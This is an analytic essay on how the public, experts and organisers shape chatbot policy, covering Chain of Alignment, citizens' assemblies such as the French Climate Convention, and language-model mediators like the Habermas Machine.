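The comparison is less informative than it looks, because the 76 per cent was for a single clause of the medical policy and the newer figures are for whole sets of objectives. That clause told the chatbot to respond kindly in a mental health crisis and suggest a counsellor, therapist or helpline. Americans can also evidently agree on detailed rules when they like the content, since some specific instructions in the 2023 policies were almost as popular as the later objectives. For example, 94 per cent wanted the chatbot always to suggest consulting a medical professional about vaccines, and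 the same share wanted it to protect the privacy of people caught up in a conflict.

A fair test would randomly assign people to vote on either objectives or rules for the same conversations. It would also include some objectives that people disagree on, because otherwise high support might only show that the objectives were bland.

### What the vote can't correct

The experts rewrote the public's objectives before anyone voted on them, which gave them some influence over ends as well as means. Konya and colleagues say that the experts were supposed to stay consistent with what participants had said, and that the public vote would catch any changes of meaning that the experts or GPT-4 introduced. The vote does protect against objectives the public dislikes, but it protects poorly against omissions, because voters can't restore an objective that isn't on the list. They were also unlikely to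 notice what was missing, since other people had written the original statements.

The 2023 process handled this better because participants could comment on the experts' version before the final vote. Omissions would be much easier to spot if Chain of Alignment included that stage and participants saw the drafts before and after the experts' changes.

Leaving out a disputed objective because it misses the threshold can also decide the dispute in favour of people who support the opposing objectives. Suppose 70 per cent of participants want the chatbot to respect a user's decision not to seek help. That is too few for the objective to pass, while objectives about getting people to seek help pass easily. The experts then write rules to serve only the objectives that passed, and a chatbot that keeps pressing a reluctant user may lose no points.

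Konya and colleagues call the thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and say they were looking for the will people share, leaving conflicts for future work. In their 2023 paper, they had already suggested an ordinary vote count for when somebody must decide and no consensus exists. They also proposed a formula with two adjustable settings, which control how much the least supportive group can hold back the result and how much a group's size matters. Organisers could use it to choose a point between majority rule and a near-veto for each group, but they would still have to justify that choice to the people who lost.

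### Aims that everyone shares

Near-unanimous objectives may also be too general to decide hard cases. One objective for high-risk conversations is that the user "takes appropriate positive action to mitigate the urgency of their situation". Almost nobody would vote against that, but for the hopeless user "appropriate" could mean calling a crisis line, ringing a friend or going to bed. Experts can predict what each would achieve. If calling a crisis line is safest but the user has said they don't want to, the experts also have to decide how much the user's wishes count.

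In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which acceptable values conflict. They randomly paired values from a list of 3,307 that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had models write requests that forced a choice between the two. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's computing costs.

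Twelve models from four companies answered about 300,000 scenarios, and more than 70,000 of these produced substantial disagreement among most of the models. Three models then judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. The judges found problems with all five models' answers in 1.1 per cent of randomly sampled scenarios, and in 5.1 per cent of scenarios where the five disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of these failures to contradictions and ambiguities in the Spec.

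The requests were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't measure how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use. But the study shows that even a long specification with detailed rules leaves many conflicts unresolved. A short list of popular objectives would probably leave more.

Zhang and colleagues also found that any two of the judges agreed only about 70 per cent of the time. This is a concern for Chain of Alignment, which relies on one model as its grader. Konya and colleagues expect precise rules to reduce the problem. They criticise principles such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" because the model applying them, rather than the public, has to decide what is good.

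Anthropic, by contrast, prefers to rely on judgement. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes the warning in Claude's constitution that rules "fail to anticipate every situation". Both concerns are reasonable. Experts make the hard choices when they write precise rules, while broad principles leave more of those choices to the model. The public keeps control only if it settles the most important conflicts before experts or a model have to.

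### Later work on the experts' rules

For *PolicyPad* (2025), Feng, Kuo and colleagues observed 19 workshops in early 2024 at which nine mental health experts drafted rules for a model with OpenAI. Three of the researchers had also worked on Chain of Alignment. The experts had no model that followed their drafts, so they couldn't see what effects the rules had. One expert warned that a rule that seems good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". This matters for Chain of Alignment because its weights depend on experts' predictions about the effects of rules.

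The researchers then built a shared editor in which experts could change a rule and immediately see how a model's answers changed. They tested it with 22 experts in mental health or law, working in eight groups. About 52 per cent of the statements written with the full tool were new compared with published policies, against 18 per cent with a simpler version. But other experts in the same field didn't rate the resulting policies any higher.

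Some of the new rules apply to the hopeless user. One group wanted the chatbot to give crisis information with very little other text. Another wanted it to say early that the conversation was not confidential and to ask whether the user had questions about that. A user who gets this warning can decide what to reveal before saying anything that could trigger an alarm and bring in a stranger.

The experts also disagreed on questions that their training couldn't fully settle. Some would let a chatbot act like a therapist temporarily, because people often wait a long time for professional care. Research can test whether this helps, but deciding whether the benefit justifies encouraging people to confide in a machine is partly a matter of values. Feng and colleagues noticed that participants rarely challenged one another directly, perhaps out of politeness. Experts in a small workshop can therefore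 settle such a question without anyone recognising that it was one for the public to decide.

They suggest holding citizens' assemblies in parallel with expert groups and combining the results, possibly with Polis, but they haven't tested this. *AI-Voyager* (2026) provides some encouraging evidence from a related field. Lay people used an AI tool to examine laws on AI and identified places where the rules were underspecified, so they contributed something other than preferences.

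A panel could do the same for a chatbot. Konya and colleagues have good reason not to ask the public to vote on the experts' rules, because the votes would again mix wishes with predictions. But members could read the rules alongside sample conversations and point out where the experts had made a choice of values. For example, the rule against unsolicited advice on personal decisions looks purely clinical, but when a user's partner is violent, it involves a choice between protecting the user and leaving the decision to them. The panel could say which should take priority, and the experts could rewrite the rule to match.

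## How experts and organisers steer a panel, and what limits them

Panel members looking for hidden value choices in experts' rules can challenge only what they are shown. Other people choose the panel's question, reading and witnesses beforehand, and may also draft its conclusions.

Newig's *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?* reviews 92 empirical studies of mini-publics. It finds that experts influence what panels discuss and recommend, and that whether this influence is undue depends on the design of the process and its political setting. Experts had more influence when time was short, when the subject was highly technical, and when organisers chose experts from too narrow a range or without explaining how. Panels with plenty of time, competing experts and neutral facilitators consistently reinterpreted what experts told them and reached their own judgement.

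Influence over a panel is a problem when a different but equally accurate selection of facts would have led the same people to another answer, and they had no way of knowing this. Influence alone does not prove steering, because a panel should change its mind when it learns, for example, that an alarm misses half the people in danger.

Some of the people who make that selection never speak to the panel. In *Architects and Engineers*, Moore (2021) distinguishes two kinds of technocrats, people who exercise power through special knowledge. Engineers solve problems, while architects design the system in which other people choose. A psychiatrist who urges a panel to pick the sensitive alarm is an engineer, and members can argue with her. Whoever decided that the panel would choose between two alarms is the architect.

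### The remit

In 2019 the French government asked 150 randomly chosen citizens for measures to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". President Macron had announced this Citizens' Convention for Climate after the Gilets Jaunes ("yellow vests") protests, which began partly over a planned rise in the carbon tax. The prime minister described the process as "co-construction" but did not explain how citizens would share the work with the experts and organisers.

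In *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*, Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022) tried to find out who had done what at the Convention. They belonged to a group of 30 social scientists who watched it over nine months, surveyed its members and analysed their votes.

A governance committee set the Convention's agenda. Its members came from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities, and two further seats rotated among the citizens. The committee divided the Convention into five groups, on housing, work and production, transport, food, and consumption. These subjects mostly concern how people use energy, so the Convention largely left aside how France should produce it. The choice of subjects was enough to keep nuclear power out of the recommendations, even without witnesses arguing against it.

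The citizens did change the agenda on the carbon tax. The committee had planned a discussion of the tax and invited economists to present the arguments for and against it. A few citizens angrily interrupted, saying they were not there to make up for the government's failures, and the Convention dropped the subject. In the last working session, 57 per cent voted for a five-year moratorium on any discussion of raising the tax, and 28 per cent voted against.

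Giraudet and colleagues count this as a sign of independence, and it does show that the committee could not impose a topic. But it is less clear that the citizens as a whole wanted to drop it, since 72 of the 136 who answered a survey in the first session had supported raising the tax. If members can change an agenda only by protesting, the most forceful of them may set it for everyone else.

A fixed procedure for adding options would be fairer. Late in the process, the Convention put any amendment to a vote if at least 20 citizens supported it. Organisers could use a similar rule at the start and let, say, a tenth of the members add an option. The experts would then have to estimate its effects alongside the rest. Without such a rule, a panel asked "How sensitive should the alarm be?" can't answer that there should be no alarm, or that the money should go to crisis counsellors.

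Experts need time to produce figures for an option nobody had considered, so organisers need to leave several weeks between sessions. The French citizens asked for and got a seventh session beyond the six planned. The Convention cost €6.7 million, up from an initial budget of €4.5 million, though strikes and the pandemic had also disrupted its schedule.

### The briefing

A briefing can steer a panel without containing a single false statement. The sensitive alarm, for instance, catches 8 of the 10 people in danger among 1,000 users and intrudes on 50 others. A writer could describe that alarm in three ways:

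- It reaches 80 per cent of the people in danger.
- It leaves alone 95 per cent of the people who are not in danger (940 of 990).
- It is wrong 86 per cent of the time it goes off (50 of 58 alerts).

The first two make the alarm sound accurate, and the third makes it sound broken. The order of topics can have a similar effect, because it suggests what the decision is about:

| The briefing opens with | What members would probably discuss first | Answer it favours |
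|---|---|---|
| Clinical outcomes: the alarm reaches 8 of the 10 people in danger | How to reach the other two | The sensitive setting |
| Legal liability: a family may sue over a death that the chatbot could have flagged | How the company can show that it acted | An alert, or a crisis number, in every doubtful case |
| Privacy: 50 of 58 alerts expose someone who was never in danger | Who reads the messages, and what they do next | The strict setting, or no alarm |

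The liability opening is the most troubling of the three because the panel would start by advising a company on its legal risk, when it is supposed to decide how a chatbot should treat a distressed user. A chatbot that recites a crisis number and ends the conversation might be easy to defend in court but useless to the user. Members need to know about the law, since it may rule out some options, but they could learn about it after discussing what they want.

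The usual safeguard, as in Fishkin's polls, is an oversight board with members from opposing sides. A privacy campaigner on the board would insist on the third figure, and a suicide-prevention charity on the first. Publishing the briefing before the panel meets would give outsiders time to point out anything the board had missed.

Organisers could also test whether the way the briefing opens sways the panel. Half the members, chosen by lot, would read a version that opens with clinical outcomes, and the other half one that opens with privacy. Each member would then write down privately how many needless intrusions they would accept to reach one more person in danger. If the two halves gave very different answers, the organisers could show everyone the difference and let them discuss the cause.

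### Which experts speak first

Researchers in Finland tried something similar with witnesses. In March 2021 they held a weekend-long online mini-public on the country's COVID-19 restrictions, with 70 participants. On Saturday, half of them questioned a professor of public law and a sociologist. On Sunday, they questioned an epidemiologist and a hospital doctor in charge of a city's pandemic response. The other half questioned the same experts in the opposite order.

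The researchers expected health experts to make people more supportive of restrictions, and legal and social experts to make them more critical. They also expected whoever spoke first to have the more lasting influence, because they would establish what the discussion was about.

The experts framed the issue differently. The lawyer and the sociologist stressed basic rights and inequality, and took questions about emergency powers and the side effects of restrictions. The health experts worried more about people ignoring the rules, and took questions about vaccines, variants and routes of infection.

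But these frames had little effect on people's opinions. The researchers measured support for five restrictions on a combined scale from 0 to 50, and participants began at about 36. Support rose slightly in both groups while infections were rising in the country. On Saturday it rose by 0.66 points more among those who had heard the legal and social experts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. On one separate question, people who heard the health experts first moved clearly towards binding rules instead of recommendations, then moved back on Sunday after hearing the legal and social experts.

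This is somewhat reassuring about the order of witnesses. With 35 people in each group and such widely spread opinions, a simple comparison of two averages would need a gap of more than 5 points to be statistically significant. The researchers tracked each person's change, which is more sensitive, but they could still have missed a modest effect. Participants had also lived with the pandemic for a year, and 64 per cent were highly educated, compared with 23 per cent of the population. People who had never thought about alarms in chatbots might be easier to lead.

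The researchers suspect that their format protected the participants. Groups of six to eight people wrote the questions together, and each expert had about two minutes to answer, with no written briefing or lecture. The experiment can't confirm this suspicion, because no group heard the same experts lecture. Still, letting members write the questions is one of the quicker ways to give them control. It fitted into two four-hour days, and each hearing got through 10 to 13 questions.

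### Who gives evidence

The Finnish participants had no say in which four experts they questioned. Many designers of mini-publics would like panels to choose their witnesses, but organisers often take whoever is willing to come.

Researchers ran three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland in the winter of 2013–14. The juries had 47 members in all and met in three towns, each over two Saturdays. A stewarding board drew up a list of witnesses. Each jury heard one witness who was meant to be neutral, two who favoured wind farms and two who opposed them. Every witness spoke for 10 to 15 minutes and then took questions.

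The organisers had to approach 25 people to get seven speakers, and one of the seven was a member of the stewarding board because they could find nobody else. They invited several women, but none could come. They covered expenses but paid no fee. All three people who spoke for wind farms worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body.

A panel on the alarm could face the same problem. The developer would readily send an engineer for the weekend, while an independent statistician would have to give up her own time. Paying every witness the same published fee would help, although five of the seven Scottish witnesses thought payment unnecessary or inappropriate. One said being paid compromises a witness's position.

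Members found the supposedly neutral witness's introduction useful, but they and other witnesses doubted that he was neutral, and there was nobody to cross-examine him. The person who introduces a subject may therefore face less challenge than later witnesses. Organisers could have two people with different leanings write the introduction together and mark where they disagree.

In interviews, each of the seven witnesses considered their own evidence sound and doubted the evidence of others. Several thought their job was to educate the jury, and four doubted that its members could learn much in the time. Some of the evidence was poor or unsupported. The organisers had asked for slides in advance, which might have let them catch this, but nobody sent any. Vetting works only if organisers are prepared to drop a witness who ignores it, which is hard after 18 refusals.

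Jurors coped better than the witnesses expected. According to the researchers, they asked mostly about facts, worked out why the witnesses disagreed and used the evidence in their own discussions. The researchers also ran the juries, so an outside evaluation would be stronger evidence.

Members could also test some kinds of evidence better than others. Drury, Elstub and colleagues analysed the arguments in these juries and found that jurors used claims about the environment and health as default reasoning, but related evidence about economics more to what they knew about their own area. Similarly, people who have called a helpline could question a claim about what callers go through. They have no such experience to help them judge an engineer's estimate of how many people the alarm misses, so they most need a second engineer's view on that estimate.

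### Putting opponents in the same room

Experts who disagree can help a panel more if they respond to each other. At the French Convention, speakers on the same subject usually took turns, without a chance to challenge one another's evidence. Members asked several times for particular experts, but the organisers did not follow up. They also did not consistently distinguish researchers from campaigners.

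The Scottish juries had witnesses for and against wind farms appear together in two of their three sessions. All the witnesses disliked the arrangement, most of them because the subject has more than two sides. Having several witnesses sit together and answer the same question from the panel would make room for a third or fourth position. Organisers have rarely compared such formats, so the case for this one rests on experience rather than trials.

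Giving both sides equal time can mislead a panel. If nearly all specialists agreed that asking someone about suicide does not plant the idea, hearing one witness for and one against would make the matter look evenly disputed. Balance suits judgements of value, such as the choice between safety and privacy. On a question of fact, each witness should also say how many colleagues share their view and what evidence would change it, and the oversight board should check these answers. The Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review, whose panels assess proposals shortly before a public vote, gave its members a first-day exercise on disagreements of fact and of value.

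Panels can also call witnesses of their own. In an Australian project, Get to Know Nuclear, members first heard experts the organisers had picked, then chose others from a list of people who had contributed to a public inquiry. Witnesses who couldn't attend could send a recording or a written statement. Hearing the organisers' experts first matters because people who choose before they know the subject may pick witnesses who already agree with them. Recalling an earlier witness is at least as useful as choosing new ones. A member who learns on the second day that the reviewer can send the police will want to ask the engineer why he didn't mention it on the first day.

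### Facilitation

Facilitators decide when a discussion has gone on long enough and whether the group has agreed. At the French Convention, they avoided conflict and preferred seeking consensus to holding interim votes. Giraudet and colleagues also saw facilitators let citizens interrupt one another. Members were nevertheless very grateful to the facilitators, and credited them with helping to clarify what the citizens intended more often than they credited any other group.

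In the Finnish mini-public, which used trained facilitators, 90 per cent of participants fully agreed that the moderators were impartial, and 96 per cent completely rejected the suggestion that they had felt pressured to agree with others. These are good results, but participants can only report the steering they notice. If a facilitator sums up a divided conversation about the alarm as "so we all want people to be safe", that pushes the group towards the sensitive setting, and most members would probably accept the summary.

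Short private votes would be a better check. If members recorded their preferred setting before and after each discussion, a facilitator couldn't announce an agreement that the votes contradict. Organisers could also rotate facilitators between groups so that an evaluator could see whether opinions kept moving the same way with the same facilitator.

### Drafting help

Members who want their conclusions to take effect often need specialists to write them up. Macron had promised to submit the French proposals "without filter" to parliament, the government or a referendum if the citizens wrote them in a form ready to become law. Few of the citizens could draft a bill, so the governance committee appointed six legal experts and a technical group of 19. Between sessions, facilitators compiled the citizens' ideas, the technical group assessed them and the lawyers rewrote them. The final report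 was 460 pages long.

Giraudet and colleagues saw some of these advisers overstep by pushing for certain measures and discarding others. Sometimes citizens complained or facilitators stepped in, but not reliably. The measures on buildings and European farm policy strongly reflected the experts' views, but those on speed limits and the food industry were some way from what most experts had suggested. A proposal to recognise a crime of "ecocide" went beyond the government's request.

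Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the citizens kept full responsibility for the result. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that citizens could overrule the experts when they cared about an issue and knew what they wanted. When they had no firm view on an issue, such as farm subsidies, an expert could give them one without causing any disagreement that an observer could record.

The experts also failed to tell the citizens whether the measures together would cut emissions by 40 per cent, because nobody had worked it out. Members got a rough rating of each measure's effect, from low to high, only days before the final vote. Without an estimate of the combined effect, a panel cannot tell whether its proposals will meet its target.

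Paris has tried keeping members of its permanent citizens' assembly involved while officials rewrite their proposals. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues), Claudia Chwalisz describes how the assembly prepared a bill on homelessness. Citizens, politicians and civil servants met three times and turned 43 ideas into 20 recommendations, going through the text "to the comma". The members then approved the bill unanimously. Chwalisz, who heads DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, presents the process as genuine co-creation.

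Members who attend the drafting can object when a sentence no longer means what they intended, which is much better than reading the result months later. But the civil servants know which ideas are feasible, and the members mostly have to trust their judgement. The final vote was on a whole bill, so unanimity doesn't show that everyone was happy with what had been dropped.

A written record of changes would give members a firmer way to check how their recommendations were edited. Suppose a panel asks that a chatbot respect a hopeless user's wish to be left alone unless a life is at risk, and a lawyer changes the exception to "unless there is any indication of risk". The record would show both versions and the lawyer's reason, so members could see that the exception would now apply to almost every such user.

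### The final vote and the report

A panel's voting method can make its members look more united than they are. The French citizens voted on 150 measures grouped into 44 blocks, each containing 1 to 13 measures. They learned the voting rules only a few hours beforehand, and many objected, preferring to vote on each measure separately. Every block but one passed, nearly all with at least 85 per cent support.

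Suppose a block contains ten measures, and 60 per cent of the members oppose one but like the other nine. Everyone might vote for the block, even though the unpopular measure would fail in a separate vote. Giraudet and colleagues think voting by block pushed up the approval rates. Trust also contributed, since each citizen had helped to draw up only about a fifth of the measures, and citizens rated their confidence in the other groups' work at 7.8 out of 10.

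On the same occasion the citizens resisted pressure from above. Prominent members of the governance committee and of the guarantors' college, a three-person body that oversaw the Convention's impartiality, had more or less openly encouraged them to send measures to a referendum. Between 60 and 80 per cent voted against doing so for their technical proposals. Members could say no when they were asked a clear question, but because measures were grouped into blocks, they were not asked one about most of the individual measures.

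The way a panel votes can steer what it recommends. Organisers can easily fix this by announcing the voting rules at the first session, holding a separate vote on any measure that a few members single out, and printing the results next to each recommendation.

The guarantors' job was to guard impartiality, but they took sides, and one of them also gave the citizens an opinion on some of the measures. This is a warning about oversight in general. An outside evaluation is a useful second check, and the French organisers deserve credit for letting 30 researchers watch. In exchange, the researchers promised not to interfere and not to release preliminary findings while the Convention was under way. This kept them from influencing the citizens, but it also meant they couldn't report the late notice of the voting rules until it was too late to change the rules. An evaluator with the right to raise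 procedural faults in writing and in public during the process could get them corrected.

Two of nine other environmental mini-publics that the Scottish researchers examined streamed their sessions live, so any expert could spot an error in a witness's evidence. But publishing everything as it happens can also help lobbyists and other outsiders influence what a panel writes, so the French committee closed the group discussions from the sixth session. A reasonable compromise would be to broadcast the evidence, where a mistake can mislead everyone, and keep the members' discussions private until they have voted.

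### When the company runs the panel

Governments and researchers organised all the panels described so far in this section. A company that asks a panel to judge its own product can steer the panel in all the same ways, and it also controls the conversation logs and employs the engineers who would give evidence about them. It has a financial stake in the panel's answers. For example, a panel might conclude that the chatbot should stop having hours-long conversations with users who feel hopeless, and the company would then lose some of its most frequent customers.

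A company can steer a panel without intending to. OpenAI's staff chose the messages that participants judged in 2025, and people who build a product naturally think of the situations they already work on. They are less likely to ask whether the product should have a particular feature at all.

The public may not believe even a panel that behaves independently. When Giraudet and colleagues surveyed the French public in late 2020, more than 65 per cent supported each measure the Convention had proposed for a referendum. Yet among those who had heard of the Convention, 74 per cent doubted that its members were representative, and many respondents dismissed it as a government publicity exercise. A company should expect at least as much suspicion, because it has products to sell.

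Paying the organisers through an independent body would remove the most obvious pressure on them. The company could pay the full cost in advance into a fund controlled by that body, which would hire the organisers and facilitators under a contract that let them publish the results whatever they were. The company would still have a seat on the oversight board, because its staff know which proposals can't work. The board would also include a suicide-prevention charity, a privacy group and a known critic of the company, and none of them could veto a witness alone.

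Organisers who hope for another contract next year still have a reason to please the company, so the independent body should either make a fresh choice each time or hire them for several years at once. The company also still holds the data, so an outside statistician would need access to the logs under a confidentiality agreement, and the right to tell the panel if the logs don't support the company's figures. Before the panel meets, the company should publish a list of the options it would refuse to adopt and why, so that members know the actual limits of their remit.

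None of the evidence here shows how much separate funding changes a panel's conclusions. A developer could find out by drawing 200 people by lot, dividing them at random into two panels and giving both the same question about the alarm. Its own staff would run one panel and an independent organiser the other. If the company's panel accepted 20 needless intrusions to reach one more person in danger and the independent panel accepted 5, the first would choose the sensitive setting and the second the strict one. If most members of each panel had given similar answers, a gap that large would be hard to attribute to chance, and the company would have to explain it.

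## Language models as mediators

People who write up a panel's conclusions are expensive to employ and can change what its members meant. A *language-model mediator* does part of this job by reading participants' views and drafting a statement meant to win their shared support. A company running a panel on its own chatbot could have its own model do the drafting, so it matters how much influence the drafter has.

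### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known mediator comes from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Participants never talk to one another. Each deals privately with the system, usually in a group of five:

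1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from those opinions.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winning drafts.
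5. Participants rank these drafts themselves, and the same rule picks one.
6. Each person privately criticises that draft.
7. The system uses the criticisms to write revised drafts. Participants rank those too, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Each question takes about 15 minutes. The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares drafts two at a time, and near-identical drafts can't split their supporters' votes. The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model on those participants' rankings.

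### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length.

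This is a modest win, since the machine was compared with amateurs rather than professional mediators. Another 155 people, who had not been in the discussions, found the machine's statements clearer and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. They found no significant difference in whether the statements summarised opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

Criticism improved the drafts. Participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. People may simply favour a text they have worked on, so the researchers also had participants compare revisions that used their criticisms with revisions that ignored them. Participants ranked the revisions that used their criticisms higher.

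The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points and a three-to-two split scores 20. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, the equivalent of one person changing sides in one of every five discussions. Agreement didn't change among people who only read and rated one another's opinions. But the benefit may come from mediation in general, because opinions converged about as much when a human mediator's statement won.

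To check how minorities were treated, Tessler and colleagues used another model to place every opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree". People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the drafts did not just repeat the majority's position. However, this measure does not capture people's reasons. Two people might oppose an alarm that alerts a reviewer when a user seems hopeless, one because the reviewer could send the police and the other because false alarms would drive people away. Both would be at about the same point on the line, and a draft could leave out either objection without affecting the score.

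The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert testimony and the Habermas Machine can't check facts, so participants changed their views after exchanging opinions that nobody had checked. A hybrid design would need to bring in expert witnesses before the mediator started drafting.

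### Several statements instead of one

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for producing a short set of statements meant to represent groups in proportion to their size. With 100 participants and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The statements may contradict one another. The project was one of the ten that OpenAI funded in 2023.

*Balanced justified representation* is a standard for sets of statements that protects any group of at least 20 people who could have agreed on a statement. Suppose 20 people would all rate "No stranger should ever read a user's messages" at least 5 on a scale from 0 to 6. If every one of them is assigned a statement they rate below 5, the set fails the standard.

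The procedure builds the set one statement at a time. It looks for a statement and 20 people not yet represented such that the lowest rating any of them gives the statement is as high as possible. It adds that statement, sets those 20 people aside and repeats.

To prove that this works, suppose the procedure had failed the 20 people above, and consider the first of them it set aside. All 20 were still available at that point, so there was a statement that 20 people would rate at 5 or more. The procedure always takes the best statement it can find, so everyone it set aside in that round, including this person, got a statement they rate at 5 or more. That contradicts the assumption that it had failed all 20.

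The guarantee depends on perfectly predicting how a given person would rate a given statement and perfectly identifying which of all possible statements would best suit a given set of people. Fish and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o for both tasks. In a trial on abortion policy, its predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points. Its choice of the best statement is harder to check because nobody can list every possible statement.

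The trial turned 100 Americans' opinions into five statements, and another 100 people rated them. The researchers then assigned 20 of these raters to each statement in the way that made the average rating as high as possible. Of the 100 raters, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The procedure did only slightly better than a single prompt to GPT-4o, which produced a set of statements that scored 78.

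Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, acknowledge that the original guarantee no longer holds when the model makes mistakes, and they prove a weaker one. If predicted ratings can be wrong by up to one point, a group that could have had a statement its members all rate at 5 may get one they rate at only 3. If the model's statements attract only 80 per cent as much support as the best possible statements, a group needs 25 members instead of 20 to be guaranteed protection.

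A developer can use a proportional set to see which disagreements exist and roughly how many people are on each side, but someone still has to decide whether to install the alarm.

### Where the framing power goes

With both systems, developers make many of the choices that a human drafter would otherwise make, and they do so before anyone takes part. One choice is what counts as a good statement, which for the Habermas Machine is one that people endorse. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that this goal may conflict with Habermas's own theory, because Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the training target, the data and the method of combining views all reflect assumptions about what deliberation is for.

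The voting rule matters too. Suppose a mediator predicts these ratings for two drafts in a group of five:

| Draft | Four members | Fifth member | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Alert a reviewer whenever a user may be in danger | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B: Ask the user's permission before alerting anyone | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A rule that maximises average satisfaction picks A, and one that protects the least satisfied member picks B. The Habermas Machine compares rankings, so A would win by four votes to one. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that each of these methods enforces a particular account of representation. Participants should know which one the organisers have chosen.

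A voting rule can only choose among the drafts that the model writes. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine had no special mechanism for producing varied drafts, beyond avoiding exact duplicates. If all 16 drafts assume that the chatbot will have an alarm, participants can object in their criticisms but can't vote for a draft without one. They also never see the drafts that lost the simulated vote.

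The simulated vote can also be unfair. A model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, so a draft they would have liked could lose before they see it. The 2026 paper suggests showing participants the model's predictions about them and letting them correct those predictions. That would catch some errors, as long as people also saw the rejected drafts.

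A fluent draft can also hide a dispute behind a vague aim that everyone endorses. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can include several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". This is a good answer when the draft spells out the disagreement. But they concede in their 2026 paper that seeking endorsement from very large groups might lead to short, bland statements. In early tests by Fish and colleagues, the model sometimes wrote that abortion was a sensitive and controversial topic and took no position, so they added a filter to remove such statements.

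### What model-written summaries leave out

Panels and public consultations can also use a model just to summarise what people said. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models by having them summarise the opinions that 300 Americans wrote on each of ten questions. The models consistently under-represented minority views, and the order of the opinions affected the results.

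The researchers scored the 18 models with another model, which they had trained on 3,600 people's judgements of summaries. It matched another 900 people's judgements much better than general-purpose chatbots did, but its correlation with individual people's judgements was only about 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. The study is therefore better evidence of a general weakness than of how the models compare with each other.

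These findings don't contradict the DeepMind results. The Habermas Machine worked with five opinions at a time, and people in the minority could object to a draft before the system revised it. An official who pastes 300 comments into a chatbot and asks for a summary has neither safeguard.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes between leaving speakers out and misstating their positions. It warns that models can under-represent speakers because of when they spoke, since models don't attend equally to every part of a long text. Organisers could test for this by shuffling the contributions and summarising them again. Speakers are best placed to spot misstatements of their own positions, so organisers should show them the summary before anyone acts on it.

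### Mediation for a thousand people

In a 2026 paper that reports no new experiment, Tessler and colleagues ask whether AI mediation could ease what Fishkin calls a trilemma. Large-scale voting includes everyone equally but involves little deliberation, while deliberative polls offer equality and deliberation but are hard to scale. They propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten and finding common ground within each. The system would then combine the groups' statements ten at a time, and then combine the ten results.

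Participants could inspect the statements at every level, which is much easier than checking one text meant to represent 1,000 people. But if a view held by one person in ten were spread evenly, it would have only one supporter in each group. If the first statements left it out, it would be missing from all the later rounds. The developers would need to test for this before relying on the method, for example by giving some residents an unusual objection and checking whether it reached the final text.

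AI mediation may also put off some of the people it is meant to include. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An AI-mediated panel on chatbots would then lose some of the people most likely to object to chatbots, and even a perfectly fair AI drafter couldn't make up for their missing views.

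### Accepting a decision one opposed

People on the losing side may accept a decision more readily if they think the process was fair. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 181 people that tested one way to encourage this. An AI interviewer had recorded people talking about their lives and their views on work policies, such as a $30 minimum wage. Some participants used a display that arranged the interviewees by their predicted support for a proposal, and listened to three with different positions. All participants then learned of decisions that went against their preferences.

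Those who had used the display considered the decisions more legitimate, trusted the process more and understood other people's views better. They were not consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed with them. In a smaller study of 44 students, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026, *Agora*) found that hearing people's reasons as well as seeing their predicted support improved students' self-reported ability to take other perspectives and led them to write policies that acknowledged more points of view.

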